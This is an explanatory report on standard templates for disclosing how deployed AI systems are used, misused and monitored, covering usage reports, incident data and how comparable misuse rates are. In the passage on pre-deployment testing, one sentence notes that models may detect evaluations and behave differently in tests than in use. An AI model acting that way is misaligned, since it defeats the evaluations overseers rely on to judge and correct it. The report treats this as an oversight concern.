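# Standard templates for disclosing information about AI systems after deployment

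## What post-deployment information is and who holds it

Post-deployment information means facts about an AI model or system that emerge once it is in real use. These include who uses it and for what, what goes wrong, what users complain about, and how its use affects jobs, energy demand and society. A template for disclosing these facts would be a fixed set of fields, with definitions and instructions, that different organisations fill in the same way.

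In early 2025 there was no common template for disclosing information about AI systems after deployment. Pratt and Tanjaya wrote in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* that "standardized templates for disclosing this information do not yet exist", and they expected early documentation efforts to help shape them. They made this remark in a paragraph about open models. Anyone can download the weights of an open model (the learned numbers that make it up) and run it where the provider, the organisation that developed and released it, can't observe its use. But they also describe a general lack of agreed standards, templates and responsibilities across industry and government.

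Pratt and Tanjaya wrote for the Partnership on AI, which describes itself in its *Annual Report 2025* as a nonprofit community of academic, civil society and industry organisations. A working group of 18 organisations met six times to discuss the project, and contributors sent more than 100 comments on the draft, though the Partnership kept the final say over the text. The text is about foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. Companies build many different products on these models.

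### Four practices and three categories

Pratt and Tanjaya divide the field into four practices, each of them something a provider could do with what it knows.

The first item on the list is usage information, which includes activity data (what people type and what the model returns), usage by country or region, by sector and by use case, total time spent chatting, and information on the applications that other companies have built on the model. These items vary widely in how much they expose. Conversation logs may contain someone's medical history, while a count of users per country contains almost nothing personal.

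Pratt and Tanjaya's societal impact indicators cover labour, the environment and synthetic content. The labour indicators concern the people who supply training data, the tasks that AI takes over or changes, and the workforce as a whole. The environmental indicators are computing power, emissions, energy, water and the location of data centres. For synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images and sound, a provider might report how it labels such material and how often people interact with the labels. Pratt and Tanjaya use the word "indicators" because they accept that it may be impossible to attribute a change in society to one particular model. They also treat aggregated usage data as a prerequisite for this practice. A figure for jobs or energy means little without some idea of how much people use the model.

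The practice of reporting incidents and disclosing policy violations covers records and summaries of safety incidents and of breaches of a provider's terms of use, along with the steps the provider took in response. For the practice of sharing user feedback, Pratt and Tanjaya would have providers disclose actual prompts and responses only for problematic content connected with criminal or regulated activity. The practice otherwise mostly covers which kinds of feedback users can send, how they send it on each device, and what the provider does with it. Pratt and Tanjaya left out some other matters to keep the project manageable, such as notices that a provider has updated or withdrawn a model.

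*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts post-deployment information by where in the supply chain it arises. Model integration and usage information covers which application companies and industries adopt a model, and the companies that host models usually hold it. Application usage information covers what people do with a product in context, and the product's developer usually holds it. Impact and incident information covers harms, near misses and effects on society. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop think outside observation is usually a better source for this last category than asking companies.

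Stein and colleagues also suggest data points that a government could request, including the total volume of requests a model processes, its breakdown by industry code and by region, minutes of downtime per month, the intended use of a request (such as CV screening or therapy), and the number of declined requests and closed accounts. They see a drawback to nearly every one. For example, usage by region may show competitors gaps in the market. A company that must report misuse has a reason to detect less of it, and the published figures may help attackers.

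Their central argument is that the categories are most useful when combined. Ten reported failures amount to a much higher failure rate for a product with a thousand users than for one with a hundred million. Usage data might also show that a few systems screen CVs for many employers, in which case a bias in one system would turn applicants away at many companies at once. Nobody could see that pattern from a single employer's incident log.

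### A dispute over scope

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set a narrower scope in March 2026. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring broadly as any type of measurement, continuous or not, made after a system enters at least partial operation. However, it considers only the system itself and the components that interact with it directly, excluding societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models through the economy.

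They say they excluded the wider effects to keep the project tractable, which does not imply that those effects are unimportant. They also knew of the alternatives, since Merlin Stein and Jacob Pratt both reviewed drafts. The exclusion is easy to misread because one of NIST's six monitoring categories is called "large-scale impacts". That category covers measuring *properties of the system* that have wide downstream effects, so a chatbot's tendency to treat some groups of users worse than others might qualify, but a rise in unemployment would not.

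Here is where some common items fall in each scheme.

| Information | Pratt and Tanjaya | Stein and colleagues | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people use a system for | Usage information | Application usage | Human factors |
| Spread across sectors and regions | Usage information | Model integration and usage | Outside the definition |
| User feedback | A practice of its own | Application usage | Human factors |
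| Breaches of usage policy | Incidents and policy violations | Impacts and incidents | Compliance |
| Safety incidents | Incidents and policy violations | Impacts and incidents | A method used across categories |
| Effects on jobs | Societal impact indicators | Impacts and incidents | Outside the definition |
| Downtime | Not listed | Model integration and usage | Operational |
| Decline in performance over time | Not listed | Not listed | Functionality |

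Anyone drafting a form has to settle these disagreements. A form that followed NIST would have no field for job losses or the share of hospitals that use a given model, while one that followed the Partnership would have none for outages or a slow decline in accuracy. The Partnership's scope is closer to what the public and legislators want to know, but it includes some information that no company can supply alone. A provider can report its own energy use, or how often people use its systems for accounting work, but a statistical agency would have to determine whether accountants are losing their jobs, using the provider's figures along with other data.

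### Collecting, recording and passing on

Monitoring means collecting information, documentation means recording it in a usable form, and disclosure means sharing it with the public or with a trusted party such as a regulator or a vetted researcher. A company can collect a lot of information without disclosing any of it.

Monitoring, documentation and disclosure are separate steps, as a provider's checks for abuse illustrate. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days. They may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that sort content into types. Generating and keeping these logs is monitoring. If OpenAI's staff then counted the flagged requests for each quarter by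 type of violation, they would be documenting. Disclosure would begin when the company published the count or sent it to an agency.

Pratt and Tanjaya found that providers fell short mainly at this last step, because they watched for violations and incidents but disclosed little of what they found. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of developers, similarly lists the use and impact of flagship models after release among the topics on which companies are most opaque, alongside training data and training compute.

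Some post-deployment information should not be made public. Pratt and Tanjaya give the example of a full incident report on a flaw that exposes user data. Publishing it could itself violate the users' privacy, so a redacted version may be better. In the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), however, they worry that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information into private channels, and that private disclosure alone cannot produce the trust that public disclosure can.

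### Who can see what

What a company can disclose depends on its place in the value chain, the series of organisations between the hardware and the person using the product. Pratt and Tanjaya distinguish four levels. The first consists of cloud companies and data suppliers, which hold figures on computing power and energy. The second consists of organisations that develop, adapt, distribute and host models. The third consists of deployers, which use a model in a product or service. The fourth consists of users and everyone else the product affects, together with the researchers, campaigners and regulators who study it. One company often fills several of these roles.

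ChatGPT has the simplest arrangement. OpenAI developed the model, hosts it and runs the application, though it may rent the servers. It therefore receives the prompts, answers and feedback, and can respond at once when somebody reports a fault. According to the Partnership on AI, providers in this position can learn how and why people use their models without compromising privacy.

Providers cannot learn everything from usage data. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to sort conversations into aggregate patterns. Clio's developers, cited by Rao and colleagues, caution that it cannot determine what a user intends and that chat data does not directly reveal the full effects on society. A provider may see a request for a job application letter, but will not usually learn whether the user got the job. Pratt and Tanjaya add that privacy and antitrust concerns may restrict data sharing even within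 a single organisation.

A model provider knows less about how its model is used when another company builds the product. Duolingo Max, a language-learning application, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. Duolingo knows its learners and what the exercises are for. OpenAI, as the host, receives the requests that Duolingo's software sends, but business customers expect confidentiality from their suppliers, and OpenAI may have to guess who the users are and what the requests are for. When a user notices a harmful answer, the report has to go first to the application developer, who checks it and informs the provider, who then investigates the model. The report can stall at any of these steps.

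Contracts can further limit what developers see. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes terms under which the company does not keep eligible API customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot review the content. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while its existing safety checks for these customers examine each interaction separately. In August 2026, it began previewing a system meant to detect such patterns without retaining the data. Anthropic instead required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

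Two providers could fill in the same template field, such as the share of requests that broke the rules, from quite different data. One might work from a month of stored text. The other might have only the signals its software computed as each request went through, so it couldn't recount under a new definition.

A provider may also offer a restricted-access model, which customers can reach only through a controlled service, on another company's cloud. In Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, copies the provider's software into accounts that AWS operates. The provider has no access to those accounts or to customers' prompts and completions. For certain models, however, AWS requires customers to accept a setting called "provider_data_share", which allows Amazon to keep usage data and share it with the model's provider. According to AWS's *Data retention* guide, customers choose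 their retention setting for an account or a single project within each region. A provider might therefore have detailed usage data for some customers and none for others.

The provider of an open model often has no direct access to data on how it is used. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral that Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud. Microsoft receives and processes the usage data, and the application developer deals with the users. What Mistral learns depends on what Microsoft and the developer are willing and legally able to tell it. An application developer can also rent servers and run the model on them, which makes the developer the host.

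Finally, a company or a private person can run an open model on their own hardware, where nobody else sees how it is used. Stein and colleagues think it would be hard to collect data at scale from so many small operators. A participant in a NIST workshop remarked that open-weight models are "impossible to retract". Pratt and Tanjaya consider it technically infeasible at present for providers to log the use of open models. They suggest that hosts and deployers may be better placed to report, and that providers of the most capable open models could explore digital "fingerprints" to help trace a model after release. A form addressed only to providers would miss much of the use of open models.

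### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

AI developers customarily write several kinds of documents, most of them before or at release. A datasheet explains why a dataset's makers assembled it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses suit it. A model card is a short, structured document on one model's purpose, performance and limits. A system card covers a whole product or service, including the safeguards around the model, and tends to be longer. Pratt and Tanjaya note that such documents often include a model's training data, usage policies, safeguards and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe model and system cards as attempts to record intended uses and limitations, and find that adoption is uneven.

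A card can include a little post-deployment information, if the term is understood broadly. On release day, the provider knows how much computing power the training took and where the data came from, and Pratt and Tanjaya count both towards their societal indicators. The provider can also describe how it will collect feedback. Most of the rest does not exist yet because the model has no users or incidents. The provider can list the uses it intends, but not the others people will find.

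Testing before deployment closes only part of this gap. Stein and colleagues point out that people combine models with other tools, which can unpredictably extend what the models do. Rao and colleagues mention models that could detect when they were being evaluated, which suggests they may behave differently in tests than in use.

A provider could reissue a model card every few months with new figures. The card would then be a periodic report, and readers would need to know which dates and products the figures cover and how many users they are based on. Readers would also need figures from other companies. A provider can write a model card largely from its own records, but describing how people use an open model may require records from a cloud host and from every deployer that built something on it.

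## What a reporting template contains and when it counts as standard

Norms, templates and standards differ in who has agreed to them and what those parties have agreed to, although discussions of AI disclosure often use the terms interchangeably. A company can follow one without following the others.

A norm is a shared expectation, such as that a provider will publish a model card when it releases a model. A norm can let each company decide the document's content and layout, whereas a template specifies which fields to include. Any organisation can write a template for its own staff, so having one does not show that others accept it.

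A document becomes a technical standard through the procedure used to adopt it. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards body HZN, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. A standard may contain a template, or only rules and guidelines. The glossary's broader term, "normative document", covers standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations, even though a company can usually decline to follow a code of practice.

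A legislature or regulator can also prescribe a form and require certain organisations to complete it. For example, the EU has a template for summarising the training content of general-purpose AI models and a form for reporting serious incidents.

The word "required" is especially confusing because voluntary documents use it too. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out draft templates for NIST that label some fields "required" and use "shall" in some instructions. These words describe only what a document needs in order to conform to the templates. Using the templates is voluntary, but a company that claims to follow them must fill in the required fields. The templates use "should" for recommendations and "may" for what they allow.

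Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that companies, governments and civil society first agree on norms for post-deployment documentation, which technical standards may later formalise. They add that some areas still need basic research before anyone can standardise them.

### Five tests

A template can become common without a standards body's approval, or go unused despite having it, so how a template works is more informative than its label. Five tests are useful for assessing this.

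To count as standard, a template needs shared definitions, so that two organisations with the same facts would enter the same answer. More than one organisation has to report on it, since a template used by only one is a house style. It needs a named owner who can answer questions about the fields and decide on changes. It also needs version control, because a figure collected under last year's definition may not belong in the same series as this year's. Finally, organisations have to complete the form, and readers have to rely on the results.

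The GovAI FactSheet does well on most of these tests. It is a list of 23 open-ended questions that US state and local governments put to companies selling them AI systems. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, owns it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public-sector organisations have used it. But the FactSheet is weak on shared definitions. Vendors describe how they measure performance but choose the measure themselves, so one reports how accurate its product's answers are and another reports how much time its product saves.

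*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating each completed version of a document as a fixed record of one point in time. An organisation would then issue a new version when something changes and keep the old one, so readers can see what it reported before an incident.

### The parts of a template

A template for post-deployment information needs at least ten parts. The right-hand column of this table shows how an invented company, Provider A, might fill them in when reporting breaches of its usage policy.

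| Part | What it settles | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Who answers for the figures | Provider A |
| Object | Whether the report concerns a model, a system or a company | Provider A's chat application, including its filters |
| Period | Which dates the figures cover | January to March 2026 |
| Field definitions | What counts as a case | A conversation in which the abuse classifier flagged at least one message |
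| Units | What the reporter counts | Conversations |
| Denominator | The total behind a rate | All conversations in the same application and period |
| Detection method | How the reporter finds cases | An automatic classifier, with staff checking a sample |
| Audience | Who will use the report, and for what | The public, with a fuller version for regulators |
| Cadence | How often reports appear | Every quarter, within 45 days |
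| Redaction rules | What the reporter may leave out, and how it marks the gap | Withhold user text and counts below 20, and mark each omission |

It is hard to decide how much of an AI system a template should cover. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as only its architecture and parameters. Their templates therefore exclude the classifiers that screen a model's output, even though providers usually ship these with the model. They considered a wider scope but found no principled way to include some components without including the whole system. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), an earlier plan for the same project, described documentation of whole systems as less ready for standardisation because fewer people had studied or tried it.

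A form about the model alone has no obvious place to record a change to the provider's filter, which is a serious limitation for post-deployment reporting. Replacing the filter may sharply reduce the number of harmful answers that reach users, even if the model stays the same. Most of the information in Provider A's form concerns the application.

The choice of object also depends on the audience. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) notes that some readers care about a model, some about the system around it and some about the corporation. Investors want to know about risks to a company's finances, governments about effects on society, and AI researchers want information they can use to improve safety. To decide what belongs in each report, the paper borrows the idea of materiality from financial reporting. Information is material if leaving it out,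 misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of the report's main users. For example, a benchmark score may be material to a customer choosing between models but matter little to an investor.

How often a report appears doesn't determine the period it covers. A report published in June may cover the first three months of the year or everything since release. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that a document containing post-release information show when its authors last updated that information, because readers otherwise cannot tell which period it describes.

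A template also needs rules for redaction, because a blank field could mean that nothing happened, that the provider did not check, or that it checked and withheld the answer. A good template has a different entry for each case.

### Why two percentages may not be comparable

Suppose that in one quarter, Provider A flags 10,000 of 100 million conversations and Provider B bans 5,000 of 10 million accounts.

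A: 10,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.01%

B: 5,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.05%

B's rate is five times as high, but that doesn't show that B has more misuse, because A's rate is a share of conversations and B's is a share of accounts. Suppose that A also has 10 million accounts, with ten conversations each on average. A's published rate is then consistent with 10,000 accounts having one flag each, or with 500 accounts having 20 each. In the first case, 0.1% of A's accounts had a flag, which is twice B's rate. In the second, 0.005% did, which is a tenth of B's rate.

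Converting everything to accounts would not solve the problem, because a flag is a suspicion, often raised by software alone, while a ban is a decision about a customer. B might flag 200,000 conversations in the quarter and ban only repeat offenders, while A might ban nobody. A template would need separate fields for flags, confirmed violations and penalties.

The quality of detection matters as well. Two measures describe it. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really broke the rules, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking conversations that the provider flagged. Suppose that A's classifier has 80% precision and 50% recall. Of its 10,000 flags, 8,000 are correct and 2,000 are false alarms. Those 8,000 are only half of the real cases, so the total is 16,000:

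True cases = flags × precision ÷ recall = 10,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 16,000

The true rate is 0.016% of conversations, and A has missed 8,000 cases.

Now suppose that A improves its classifier, so that recall rises to 80% while precision stays the same. Users behave as before, with 16,000 violations in 100 million conversations. The new classifier catches 12,800 of them and raises 16,000 flags in total. A's reported rate rises by 60%, from 0.01% to 0.016%, and a journalist could easily describe this as a surge in misuse. With a much worse classifier, at 20% recall, A would raise only 4,000 flags and report a rate of 0.004%, its lowest yet. This is why Stein and colleagues are concerned that mandatory misuse figures reward companies for detecting less.

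A template could include precision and recall next to each count, though recall is hard to measure. Staff can estimate precision by checking a sample of the flags, but to estimate recall they have to find cases that the classifier missed. In the original example, 8,000 missed cases lie among 99.99 million unflagged conversations, or about one in 12,500. A random sample of 125,000 conversations would contain roughly ten. Reading that many private conversations would be expensive and intrusive, and a provider that deletes conversations immediately could not go back and sample them.

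The provider could instead run the classifier on a test set of known violations. This takes much less work, but the result depends on how closely the test set resembles real misuse. A realistic template might therefore ask for the classifier's precision and the sample size, its recall and how that was estimated, and the date of any change to the classifier. B would have to supply comparable details about its bans, including how many it reversed on appeal.

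### One template or many

Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that AI companies should adopt principles that formal corporate reporting already uses. Comparability means using standard topics and formats, so that readers can follow one company over time and compare it with others. Consistency means using the same methods, boundaries and categories every year. Timeliness means publishing on a regular schedule, so that information is available when people make decisions. They also include clarity and accuracy. The invented providers fall short on comparability, and A's improved classifier would make its reporting inconsistent unless A disclosed the change.

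Wallace and Allison-Hope have both spent decades working on sustainability reporting. They also have an interest in the question, since Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which has published its own draft disclosure recommendations, and the Partnership is one of Allison-Hope's clients.

A common form can also have practical benefits. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 papers with evidence on how people use them. It found that practitioners often do not know how much detail to give, and copy existing examples that may not suit their case. With a standard form, they know what readers expect. Fixed categories can also trigger action, such as a review whenever someone selects a high-risk use. But Winecoff and Bogen warn that such categories can oversimplify risks, and that an organisation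 may overlook a risk that has no category.

Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM argue against a single template in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020). A FactSheet collects facts about how an organisation developed and deployed an AI model or service. (The GovAI FactSheet later adapted the idea for public purchasing.) The IBM team had made FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, for purposes ranging from weather forecasting to translation, and concluded that "one size does not fit all". Someone checking a model before release needs detailed measures of accuracy and bias. A business owner wants to know whether the model meets the business's needs, and a regulator may want evidence that it complies with established practice.

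Richards and colleagues propose that each organisation design its own templates. A team first asks future readers what decisions they make and what they need to know, and asks the people who build the models what information they can supply. The team then drafts questions, tries answering them itself, has the model builders fill in the template, and tests the completed template on readers. It repeats the process for other audiences.

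They illustrate this with a model that detects objects in photographs. They wrote a template of ten questions for software developers browsing IBM's model catalogue, covering matters such as the model's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, and weak points. They then imagined a city using the same model in a service that sorts residents' photos of damaged property and sends out repair crews. The city's ethics board would need a different template, with detailed questions about privacy and bias that a developer comparing models might never ask. For example, a photo might be traceable to the person who took it. If the model performed poorly on crowded streets, the city might make more repairs in affluent, less crowded areas.

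IBM's argument is strongest for descriptive documents, especially when the reader works in the same organisation and can ask questions. It is weaker for counts, such as the number of banned accounts. An investor and a regulator may want different amounts of detail about bans, but neither benefits if their reports define a ban differently. Richards and colleagues themselves expected that standards would eventually emerge and be useful for some purposes, as nutrition labels are. Allison-Hope and Wallace, on the other side, accept that a single report cannot satisfy every audience. The two sides disagree about how much the various forms should have in common.

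A standard template can combine a common core with additional modules. Winecoff and Bogen describe customisation and standardisation as the ends of a spectrum, and mention organisations adapting a standard template to different settings such as healthcare. Amironesei and Dunietz set out a detailed scheme of this kind. Their core template for models has eight top-level fields, and anyone may write a "profile" that extends it for a particular industry, type of model, level of risk or region. A profile can add fields, divide existing ones into subfields and make optional fields compulsory, but it cannot contradict the core or relax its requirements. For instance, a profile for medical datasets might require a privacy policy, while one for images of stars would probably leave it optional.

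This arrangement keeps the same information in the same place. Any information in a document that matches a core field must go in that field, and nothing irrelevant may go there. But only the field identifying the model is required. The governance field is recommended, and the other six are optional, so two conforming documents could have only the model identification field in common. Amironesei and Dunietz made the core flexible because it has to suit every kind of organisation, and they also supply a default profile with stricter requirements.

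The core also contains little specific to events after release. Its optional field on maintenance and monitoring covers who monitors the model, how they do it and how they plan to resolve incidents, but not how many incidents occurred. A company may add such figures, and a profile could require them, along with the period, unit, denominator and detection method. But since anyone can write a profile, two industry groups could produce incompatible ones, and the problem of Providers A and B would recur between the groups.

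### What templates change in practice

Three recent studies examined what happens when people fill in structured forms. None covered figures on usage, incidents or misuse, so they apply to post-deployment reporting only by analogy.

Many academic journals ask authors to disclose their use of AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) tested a digital form that asks about six activities, such as coding and drafting, and then generates a disclosure statement. Thirty-one academics each chose a paper they had helped to write and wrote a disclosure statement for it unaided. They then completed the form and could edit the statement it generated. The researchers scored each statement for six elements: the name of the AI tool, its version, where in the paper it was used, for what purpose, how much, and who takes responsibility for the text.

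Unaided statements averaged 1.90 of the six elements. Statements from the form averaged 4.42, or 4.19 after editing. The share describing where authors had used AI rose from 16% to 81%, and the share describing how much they had used it rose from 13% to 74%. The share giving the purpose changed little, because most unaided statements already included it.

Participants had read a definition that named five of the six elements before they wrote unaided, but most still left several of them out. This suggests a separate field for each item works better than a general instruction to include it. One participant first wrote that ChatGPT had helped with grammar. In the edited statement from the form, the participant disclosed that AI had also drafted or rewritten some text and generated or revised several figures or tables.

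Everyone in the study wrote unaided first, so some of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt. Ahmetoglu and colleagues devised the scoring themselves, and acknowledge that people using a form with set categories will write statements that cover more of them. They did not check the statements against records of what the participants had done, so a complete statement could still be false. The participants were also individuals describing their own work in a practice exercise, whereas a company reporting misuse of its product has to consider lawyers, competitors and its share price.

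Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 completed GovAI FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two reviewers scored the answers on a three-point scale from a rubric by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society organisation. Vendors did best at explaining the purpose of their products, where 16 of the 39 FactSheets received the top score. On training data, 22 received the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images".

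Answers about performance were also poor. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no results, and 18 of these mentioned a measure without giving a number for it. Others gave a number that nobody could check, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. No vendor reported a test on a public dataset, which would have let a buyer compare products.

The interviews help explain these gaps. The Coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and vendors saw them partly as advertising. They also worried that competitors would read their answers in the registry or obtain them through public records requests. Some vendors could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and knew little about its training data. The Coalition's review mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, which does little to discourage vague or flattering answers. Kuehnert and colleagues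 conclude that FactSheets are useful for starting a conversation between buyer and seller, but that agencies should not rely on them to judge a system's quality.

DAISY's academics mostly seemed unsure what to disclose, and a form can help with that. The vendors often had reasons to withhold information, which a form does not remove. But the two forms also differ in design, since DAISY offers set activities and levels of use while the FactSheet provides empty text boxes. Vendors might have disclosed more if the form had asked for a number, a dataset and a date in separate fields. Kuehnert and colleagues did not compare the form with another version, or with answers from vendors who had no form. They also studied voluntary answers intended for buyers, so their results cannot show how companies would report on systems already in use, or whether a legal duty would improve the answers.

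The TechOps study is most useful for understanding the work that templates create. Lucaj and colleagues wrote three linked templates, for data, models and applications, to help companies meet the documentation requirements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The application template covers some post-deployment matters, including monitoring logs, incident reports and records of retraining. They interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers in industry, and revised the templates in three rounds.

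Eight participants worried about having to enter the same information in several templates and keep every copy up to date. Lucaj and colleagues responded by colour-coding the application fields that should draw on the data and model templates. Seven participants thought that templates covering the whole life of a system could overwhelm someone responsible for one part of it. Developers said in effect that they would keep records up to date only if their software generated most of them automatically. Some did not understand why they had to document certain technical settings, and others were unsure how much they could write without giving away trade secrets. Participants found the templates easier to follow than more abstract questionnaires. The researchers added explanations and examples where people had struggled.

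These are opinions about the templates, collected by the people who designed them. Lucaj and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants' contacts, and they did not measure whether the templates made documentation more accurate or complete. They tried the templates on a dataset, a model and a safety system for construction sites, but did not have two companies independently complete the same monitoring fields and compare the results. A fairly simple test of whether the fields have shared definitions would be to give several providers the same logs and see whether they report the same number of violations.

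## Reports on how AI is used

Usage reports describe who uses an AI model, how much and for what. Leading companies have recently made more progress on reporting usage than on reporting other post-deployment information. In 2026 the Partnership on AI rated their progress since 2025 as "significant" on usage and "moderate" on the other three practices it assessed. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish recurring usage figures, but each company uses its own units, categories and exclusions.

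### Users, conversations, tokens and tasks

Four measures of use are easy to confuse. The number of users shows how many people a product reaches. A conversation is a series of messages between a user and a chatbot, and one person may have dozens in a week. A token is a chunk of text, roughly three-quarters of an English word, so token counts measure how much text the model processes. A task is what the user wants done, such as translating a letter. A provider can count users, conversations and tokens directly, but has to infer tasks from what people type.

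OpenAI mostly counts messages, the individual entries users send in a conversation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each.

How a report measures usage can change its results considerably. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared blog posts and articles produced in its chat products with those produced in Claude Code, its coding tool. The median chat had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Counting conversations would weight the two equally, but counting user messages would give the chat 13 times the weight. Among work conversations, building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many, so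 one app counts as much as about 15 explanations when usage is measured in tokens.

Counting people can also produce different results from counting sessions. Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management accounted for only 4% of sessions, perhaps because managers use Claude for other things.

Even the companies mix up conversations and messages. OpenAI's summary of the ChatGPT study mentions 1.5 million conversations, but the nearest figure in the paper is 1.58 million messages, from a sample of about 130,000 users.

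### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic's Clio shows what people do with the company's AI model, Claude, without staff reading the raw chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a process with four main steps before an analyst explores the results.

1. **Extracting features.** Clio records several "facets" of each conversation, such as its language, its number of turns and the task. Software can count the turns, while an AI model describes the task in a few words and leaves out private details. A long exchange about mould in a rented flat might become "draft a complaint to a landlord".
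2. **Clustering.** Clio converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the descriptions into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each one to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres and repeats.
3. **Describing the clusters.** A model examines sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private information.
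4. **Building a hierarchy.** Clio gathers thousands of small clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.

Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. It needs both thresholds because one person could have hundreds of conversations about the same unusual subject. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like these, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too small a cluster. Finally, a model checks the remaining summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to protect a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

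Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. It recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing, though artificial chats may be easier to sort than real ones. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final clusters, but Anthropic did this evaluation itself. Because Clio produces free text, the researchers could not easily give a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations.

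Clio's main strength is that nobody has to list the possible uses in advance. In a million Claude.ai conversations, it found that over 10% were about web and mobile app development, and that some people used Claude to run tabletop role-playing games. It also found a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines. However, categories drawn from one batch of chats may not match those from the next batch, or from another company's chats, so a template would need some fixed categories as well.

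### From conversations to occupations

The Anthropic Economic Index uses fixed categories, applying the same questions to every conversation. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic had Claude assess each conversation for the complexity of the task, the skill level, the purpose (work, education or personal), how much autonomy the AI had and whether it succeeded.

To estimate use by occupation, Anthropic classifies the task in a conversation and then maps it to the occupation that typically performs it. It can then add official wage data for that occupation. For example, marketing managers earn about $80 an hour and editors $37, and conversations mapped to marketing managers' tasks use around 2.5 times as many tokens as those mapped to editors' tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot conclusively identify the user's job this way, because the mapping describes the task. If a shop owner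 asks Claude to plan an advertising campaign, the conversation may count towards marketing managers.

The June edition also changed how Anthropic samples conversations. Previous editions each used seven days of data, such as 5 to 12 February for the March edition (Anthropic, 2026). The company now samples some conversations every day, which captures changes in use over time. In chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a one-week sample from mid-April would have given a misleading picture of the year.

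Another new classifier sorts Claude's outputs into more than 30 types. It identified an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Output types add detail that a user's occupation doesn't provide, since a teacher might want a lesson plan, a spreadsheet or an explanation of a new rule.

### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

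Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and took one message from each. An internal tool removed personal details. AI classifiers then labelled each message, using part of the preceding conversation as context, and no researcher saw the text.

The classifiers labeled each message by topic, by whether it was for work, and by whether the user was asking for information, wanted something done or was expressing a feeling. They also matched messages to work activities in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of job characteristics. For a subset of users, the researchers related these labels to employment and education data in a "clean room", a protected environment that releases only aggregate results. Each group had to include at least 100 users, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

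Nearly 80% of messages concerned practical guidance, seeking information or writing. About 49% of messages were classified as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Writing made up 40% of work messages in June 2025. Around two-thirds of all writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied.

Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages to ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of Claude, in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations. Part of the gap arises because the ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages, not just those about work. But even if every programming message to ChatGPT had been for work, programming would have made up at most about 16% of work messages (4.2 ÷ 27, where 27% is the lowest work share in the period). The researchers think the two products also attract different users.

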